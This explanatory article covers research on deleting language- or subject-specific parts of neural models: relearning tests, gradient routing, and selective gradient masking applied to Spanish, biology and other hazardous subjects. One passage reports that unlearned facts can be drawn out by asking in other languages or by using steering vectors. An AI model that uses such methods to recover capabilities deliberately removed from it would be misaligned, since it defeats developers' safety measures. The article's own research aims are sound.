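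Researchers trained models on German for 8,400 updates and then switched them to French. To see how much German was left, they measured how often a model correctly predicted the next token from the audio and the preceding words. After 4,000 updates on French, accuracy in German was 25.9 percent. It was 25.4 percent when the decoder received shuffled input instead of real audio, so the model had practically stopped using German speech. The model eventually reached 93.6 percent in French, compared with 93.7 percent for a model trained only on French.

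The researchers then trained the models on German and counted the steps to 70 percent accuracy. Models that had been trained on German before needed 14.3 percent fewer steps than models trained only on French, and 12.8 percent fewer than models that had started with English and switched to French. Early training on German itself must therefore have helped, not just starting with a language other than French.

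To find where the advantage came from, Plantinga and colleagues compared how different models represented the same 500 recordings internally. Traces of the first language remained in the first four encoder layers, with almost none in the other eight. The researchers then exchanged groups of layers between the formerly German models and the French-only ones, briefly trained the combined models on French so the parts would fit together, and taught them German again. They write in the abstract that replacing the earliest layers removed the advantage, but in the results section they report only that the gap between the models was smallest after that exchange. The early layers evidently matter most, but they may not account for the whole advantage.

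Judged by relearning speed, these models had lost most of their German, since they needed only about 14 percent fewer steps to learn it than models that had never been trained on it. Long training on French can change every weight in the network, which may be why it removed so much more than the brief suppression of Korean did. Deleting a few neurons leaves nearly all the weights unchanged, so it probably resembles the Korean case more closely.

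The location of the traces suggests the same. In several text models, LAPE finds most language-specific neurons in the last quarter of the layers, so deleting them would leave the early layers intact. But in a speech model, the traces of a lost language might be elsewhere, because its early layers process raw sound, which a text model doesn't do.

### How much text might be enough?

If the surviving parts of a model still hold most of a language, a small amount of text might bring it back. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues hints at this, although they used an intact Mistral model. They trained only the neurons that PLND had selected for one language, using 400 Wikipedia articles in that language. The table shows average scores over four tests of maths, reading, knowledge and summarising. The English row is the average for the four trained models.

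| Language tested | No training | Random neurons trained | Selected neurons trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.1 | 40.8 | 44.6 |
| Vietnamese | 32.7 | 32.7 | 34.9 |
| Thai | 25.6 | 25.2 | 28.5 |
| Arabic | 21.7 | 21.2 | 23.4 |
| Swahili | 15.1 | 15.1 | 16.9 |

English improved more than any of the languages the researchers trained on, although they used no English text, so much of the gain may have come from something the languages share. In a similar test with five languages that the model knew better, 800 articles gave worse results than 400, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to overfitting to Wikipedia. Mondal and colleagues found no benefit from training language-specific neurons, but they trained on labelled examples of a task instead of plain text. They suggest that adjusting the attention layers had already taught the model the task.

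The result is ambiguous evidence about relearning. The neurons that improved with so little text are the ones a deletion would destroy, and training the same number of random neurons achieved nothing. But someone retraining a damaged model could adjust all its remaining weights, not just 0.1 percent of them.

### Supplying the language in the prompt

A prompt can change what the remaining weights do, although it can't repair any weights. In the invented example where a mask cut the probability of starting in French from 71 to 24 percent, a page of French in the prompt might raise the French score and bring the probability back to 71 percent. The prompt would have restored the model's choice of French, using an ability that the mask had left in place.

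A prompt could also supply part of the language, such as a word list or translated sentences, and the model could copy the words and imitate the patterns. But a model that had never learned French could do some of this too, so an improvement with a French prompt isn't enough to show that French had survived. Researchers would have to give the same prompt to a model that had never learned French and compare the results.

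The closest evidence is about unlearning facts, not whole languages. Xiang and colleagues warn that after a model has unlearned facts in one language, questions in certain other languages can be better at drawing them out. They also report that steering vectors may recover such facts. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to the model's internal vectors while it runs, so using one, unlike prompting, requires access to the model's internals. Both findings suggest that unlearning often leaves the content in place and blocks only some of the ways to reach it.

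To measure how far a prompt can restore a masked language, a researcher could compare the loss on the first 50 tokens of a French text with the loss on tokens 950 to 1,000, in both the masked model and the intact one. A single perplexity figure averages over the whole text, so it can't be used for this comparison. If the gap between the two models shrinks as the text goes on, the preceding French is helping the masked model to recover.

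### An experiment that would settle the question

The missing experiment would take little computing with a small model. Lee and colleagues trained their language models in two to three days on four graphics processors. A researcher could train one model on English, Spanish and Korean text, and a second on the same English and Spanish text alone. The researcher would then find the first model's Korean neurons, set all their weights to zero and hold them at zero so that later training can't restore them. Finally, both models would be trained on the same Korean documents in the same order.

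The result would be the saving in steps to a fixed score:

saving = 1 − (steps for the model with deleted neurons / steps for the never-trained model)

If the never-trained model needs 1,000 steps and the edited model needs 50, the saving is 95 percent, and the deletion only suppressed Korean. If the edited model needs 950, the saving is 5 percent, and the deletion came close to removing Korean. On the same scale, the speech models' saving was 14 percent.

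The never-trained model should also lose the same number of neurons from the same layers, because a smaller network may learn more slowly. Suppose the model with its Korean neurons deleted needs 900 steps to learn Korean, and the never-trained model needs 1,200 after losing as many neurons. The first model needs 25 percent fewer steps, which would mean some Korean had survived. A comparison with the complete never-trained model would miss this if that model also needed 900 steps. Lo and colleagues' experiment did not include a never-trained model with neurons removed.

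The target should be either a Korean loss that logit calibration alone can't reach or a score on a reading test. Several targets would be better still, since a model might regain the easy parts of a language at once and then progress no faster than a model learning it for the first time. Each model should also train at several learning rates, as in the Korean experiment, so that the effect of a poor setting isn't mistaken for lasting damage.

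If the model with deleted neurons relearned the language much faster than the never-trained model, swapping parts between the two would help locate the source of the advantage, as it did for speech. The researcher could give the model with deleted neurons the other model's token vectors or attention weights and see which swap slows relearning most. Shilov and colleagues have already run a relearning test against a never-trained control, but on a model they had trained from the start so that they could cut one language out.

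## Can a model be trained so that one language can be cut out?

A small model can be trained this way. Shilov and colleagues trained one on English and Spanish so that its Spanish depended on a small part of the network they had chosen in advance. When they deleted that part, the model predicted Spanish text about as badly as one that had never been trained on any. They didn't test how fast it could relearn Spanish.

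The neuron searches in the earlier sections all start from a finished model, where training has put each language wherever that happened to reduce the loss. A search can then miss much of a language, as LAPE does in Llama-3.1-8B. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Gradient Routing* that models may relearn a concept so quickly after researchers delete its neurons because it is very hard to find exactly the right parts after training. They instead choose the parts before training and control what the model learns there.

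Cloud and colleagues cite earlier multilingual models, from 2020 to 2022, that send text through different modules according to its language. They also tested a similar design, DEMix, in which each kind of text has its own feed-forward layers. They found that removing unwanted material worked only if every text had the right label, because unlabelled text trains the general layers, which then learn the unwanted material.

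### Blocking gradients

In each training step, the model makes predictions on some text, and the training procedure measures their error, called the loss. It then works backwards through the network to compute a gradient for every weight, a number used to adjust the weight to lower the loss. Gradient routing blocks some of these gradients, depending on the text, without changing the predictions. The whole network therefore helps to predict a Spanish sentence, but only the chosen part learns from it.

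Cloud and colleagues tried this with a topic instead of a language. They trained a model of 28 million weights on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees or forests. They added extra neurons to some layers, directed the learning from selected words in the forest stories to those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. When they had labelled only some of the forest stories, this method reduced the model's ability on forest stories more than leaving the labelled ones out of the training data did. It also made the model worse at the other stories.

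Training on unwanted text can work better than leaving it out, which Cloud and colleagues explain by an effect they call absorption. Once the labelled stories have trained the reserved neurons to predict forest stories, these neurons also help predict the unlabelled ones, so the rest of the network has less error to correct. The gradient on the correct token's score has size 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. If the reserved neurons raise p from 0.1 to 0.8, the gradient shrinks from 0.9 to 0.2, and the other neurons learn much less from that token.

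In a larger model, Cloud and colleagues directed only the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream, but "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that entry.

### Selective gradient masking, step by step

Shilov and colleagues published a stricter version, selective gradient masking, in December 2025. Before training, they reserve a few attention heads and neurons in every layer for the target language. What happens next depends on the label of each text:

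| Text | Weights used for prediction | Weights that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled Spanish | All | Reserved weights and token vectors |
| Labelled English | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Suppose a reserved weight is 0.50, an ordinary weight is 0.80, and a Spanish sentence gives them gradients of 2 and 3. The simplest kind of training subtracts a fixed fraction of the gradient, say a tenth, from each weight, so the weights become 0.30 and 0.50. If the sentence has a Spanish label, the method sets the ordinary weight's gradient to zero, so that weight stays at 0.80 and the reserved weight still becomes 0.30.

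While the model trains on labelled English text, the researchers hold the reserved weights at zero so that it learns to handle English without them. Otherwise English might come to depend on those weights too. After training, the researchers set all the reserved weights to zero, which removes whatever the model stored there.

The 2024 method blocks gradients at the outputs of neurons and layers instead of at the weights. This also cuts off the signal to earlier layers and still lets Spanish text change some weights outside the reserved part. In the Spanish experiment, the newer method did less damage to English and more to Spanish than the 2024 method at every labelling error rate tested.

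### Removing Spanish

The bilingual model has 64 million weights in 12 layers. Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer. That comes to about 1.2 million weights, less than 2 percent of the model.

The training text was children's stories in English and their Spanish translations by Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model. The English stories contain 466 million tokens and the Spanish ones 718 million, because the tokenizer was built mainly for English and splits Spanish words into more pieces. With perfect labelling, all the Spanish text and a quarter of the English text had labels.

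The obvious alternative is to leave the Spanish stories out of the training data. If every story is labeled correctly, the resulting model has never seen Spanish, so the researchers don't expect masking to do better.

Filtering gets much worse when the labels contain mistakes. If 1 percent of the Spanish stories are unlabelled, about 7 million Spanish tokens stay in the training data, and the filtered model learns from them. With the same 1 percent unlabelled, the masked model's Spanish loss was almost as high as that of a model trained on no Spanish. The researchers measured these losses after logit calibration, so a general drop in the probability of Spanish tokens is unlikely to explain the result.

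The method made the model somewhat worse at English. Its final English loss was about the same as that of the model trained with 99 percent of the Spanish filtered out when that model was 80 percent of the way through training. The masked model also processed about two and a half times as much text, because it trained on the Spanish too. In return, the developer can use the model in Spanish until they delete the reserved weights.

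In an appendix, Shilov and colleagues varied the labels much more widely. Masking had an especially large advantage when the labels covered between 40 and 80 percent of the Spanish text, and little or none when they covered all of it. The model's English suffered most when the labels were accurate. Masking therefore makes more sense for material that is hard to label. It is usually a poor choice for an actual language, because software can identify Spanish so reliably that filtering would be simpler and cheaper.

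### How much Spanish leaks into the rest of the model?

Unlabelled Spanish text can change any weight, so some Spanish may end up outside the reserved part. To measure how much, the researchers trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish. They then looked for the amount of Spanish that gave the same Spanish loss as the masked model after deletion.

In their example, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the masked model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage is the ratio of the two:

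965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.0067

The rest of the network learned less than 1 percent of what it could have learned from the unlabelled text. This share, called leakage, stayed between 0.5 and 2 percent as long as no more than 40 percent of the Spanish text was unlabelled. With filtering, leakage is 100 percent by definition, because the model learns normally from any Spanish text the filter misses.

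These figures may be too low because Shilov and colleagues did not calibrate the losses in this test, to keep the comparison between model sizes simple. If part of the high Spanish loss came only from a general drop in the probability of Spanish tokens, the masked model would match an ordinary model that had seen less Spanish than the masked model had absorbed.

Leakage was lower in larger models, over a range from 8 to 64 million weights. Every model had the same number of reserved neurons, so they made up an eighth of each layer's neurons in the smallest model and a thirty-second in the largest. The larger models also trained on more text, which could partly explain the lower leakage.

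Shilov and colleagues also checked whether absorption takes place by giving a trained model Spanish text without a label and comparing the gradients with the size of the weights. Spanish mostly changed the reserved weights, and English mostly changed the ordinary ones. But the gradients on the ordinary weights were only slightly larger for English than for Spanish. Since those weights evidently learned little Spanish, they suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size.

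### The relearning test used biology

Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a relearning test for Spanish. Shilov and colleagues ran that test on a separate model of 254 million weights, which they had trained on English Wikipedia with biology as the target. They reserved one head and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. After deleting these, they trained all the weights on a mixture of biology and other text until the model predicted biology as well as an ordinary model did:

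| How the researchers had removed biology | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The model trained without biology articles is the closest to one that never had the ability. The RMU model needed 85 percent fewer steps than it did, so RMU had mostly suppressed biology rather than removed it, much as it had suppressed Korean in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. The masked model needed no fewer steps, which by this measure counts as removal.

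The masked model could have been slow partly because it was slightly worse in general. To check this, the researchers repeated the test with filtered models that they had stopped training early, at a similar level of general performance. The masked model again took about as long as the one trained without biology articles, but its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the biology was only suppressed.

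The model had also never learned biology very well. Even before the reserved weights were deleted, it predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 85 percent less computing. After deletion, the figure rose to 99 percent. For a looser version, with four times as many reserved neurons and fewer blocked gradients, the figure was 30 percent before deletion but only 88 percent after. A developer who wants the ability to be strong until it is deleted may therefore have to accept a less complete removal.

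Spanish might return faster than biology did because labelled Spanish text could change the bilingual model's token vectors, whereas labelled biology text could not change them in the biology test. These vectors make up about 40 percent of the bilingual model's weights and remain when the reserved part is deleted. They could still hold information that speeds up relearning, such as which Spanish words have similar meanings. A relearning test against a model trained only on English would show how much this matters.

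### Does it work in larger models?

Shilov and colleagues describe their results as a proof of concept because they used small models and measured only loss. They did not test whether the bilingual model could write Spanish or answer questions about a Spanish story. Children's stories also use a small vocabulary and simple sentences, so removing Spanish from a model trained on newspapers, novels and websites might be harder.

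Later work has used larger models, but not to remove human languages. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small removable modules to every feed-forward layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They trained models of 50 million to 5 billion weights, though only once at each size from 2 billion up. Removing modules had nearly the same effect as leaving their subjects out of the training data, and this held after brief retraining on about half a million tokens per subject.

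In one experiment with an 800-million-weight model, half the training text had no label. With the modules removed, the model predicted the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60 percent of its training. A model trained on filtered text matched an ordinary model after 85 percent, so the modules' advantage over filtering when labels are missing extends beyond toy stories. Larger models also fell further behind ordinary models on the removed subjects, though Roland and colleagues note that they were still better at those subjects than smaller ones. The researchers don't yet know how to turn such a model into a chatbot without weakening the separation.

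*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports experiments with models of up to 32 billion weights, in which the researchers froze the original model and trained small added modules. This could keep a newly learned behaviour separate, but it couldn't remove a language that the frozen model already knew.

### Which abilities separate on their own?

Ordinary training separates some abilities without any gradient masks. In August 2026, Armstrong and colleagues compared two groups of categories in chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. One group was English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. The other covered four subjects, all in English: quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science.

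They calculated each neuron's share for a category by dividing its average activity on that category by the sum of its averages on all four. A neuron with averages of 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 has a share of 0.9 / 1.5, or 60 percent, for the first category. For each category, they then switched off the 2 percent of neurons with the highest shares and subtracted the effect of switching off random neurons, as in their Chinese test on Mistral.

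| | Subjects | Languages and code |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a share above 60 percent | None of 939,008 | 0.65 to 1.14 percent |
| Measure of damage | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | Loss |
| Damage to the target divided by damage to the others | At most 2.4 | 37 to over 500 |
| Largest overlap between two sets | 1.6 percent | 0.3 percent |

A simple classifier could still identify the subject of a question from the model's internal activity more than 85 percent of the time. So an ability can be easy to detect in a model's internal activity even if it has no neurons that can be switched off separately.

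Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the training text. Chinese and English use mostly different tokens, so Chinese text repeatedly adjusts one group of weights and leaves many others unchanged. Questions about cells and equations share most of their words and grammar, so both adjust the same weights. They conclude that separate groups of neurons form only where the training texts use mostly different tokens. By this account, a language that shares many tokens with English should be harder to remove than one with its own script.

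The explanation is plausible, but they tested it only on models that were already trained, without varying the training text. One could test it directly by training two models on the same English and Spanish stories, but with the Spanish respelled for one model in an alphabet that English doesn't use. If the explanation is right, Spanish should be easier to remove from that model.

The table probably also overstates the contrast. Multiple-choice accuracy tends to change less than loss when researchers switch off language neurons, so part of the gap between 2.4 and 500 may come from the choice of measure. The largest ratios also come from dividing by numbers close to zero, as in Mistral, where the average damage was 3.37 to the target and 0.006 to the others. The small overlap between the language sets doesn't explain why languages separate, since the subject sets hardly overlap either.

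A test on 150 school maths problems in English shows what the loss figures leave out. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with switching off random neurons:

| Neurons off | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +1.3 | −13.3 | −2.0 |
| Code | −17.3 | −24.0 | −16.0 |
| Spanish | −4.0 | 0.0 | −3.3 |
| Chinese | −1.3 | −10.0 | +0.7 |

Code looked about as detachable as a language when measured by loss, but switching off its neurons severely harmed maths in all three models. Switching off the Spanish neurons had little effect on maths. Switching off the Chinese neurons also had little effect, except in Llama.

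Armstrong and colleagues suggest that Llama learned more maths from Chinese text than the other models did. That is hard to believe, because one of the others is Qwen, a Chinese model, which lost only 1.3 points. Chance may have played a part, since a difference of 10 points is only 15 problems, and switching off random neurons raised Qwen's score by 5 points.

Armstrong and colleagues found no strongly biomedical neurons in ordinary models, but Shilov and colleagues trained a model whose knowledge of biology they could delete by removing 64 neurons and one attention head per layer. Gradient masks can therefore separate an ability that shares most of its tokens with everything else, so the token explanation has limits. However, deleting biology also damaged other subjects. The model then predicted text about medicine, chemistry and the environment only as well as an ordinary model trained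 with 38 percent less computing. The penalty on history, geography and culture was about 5 percent.
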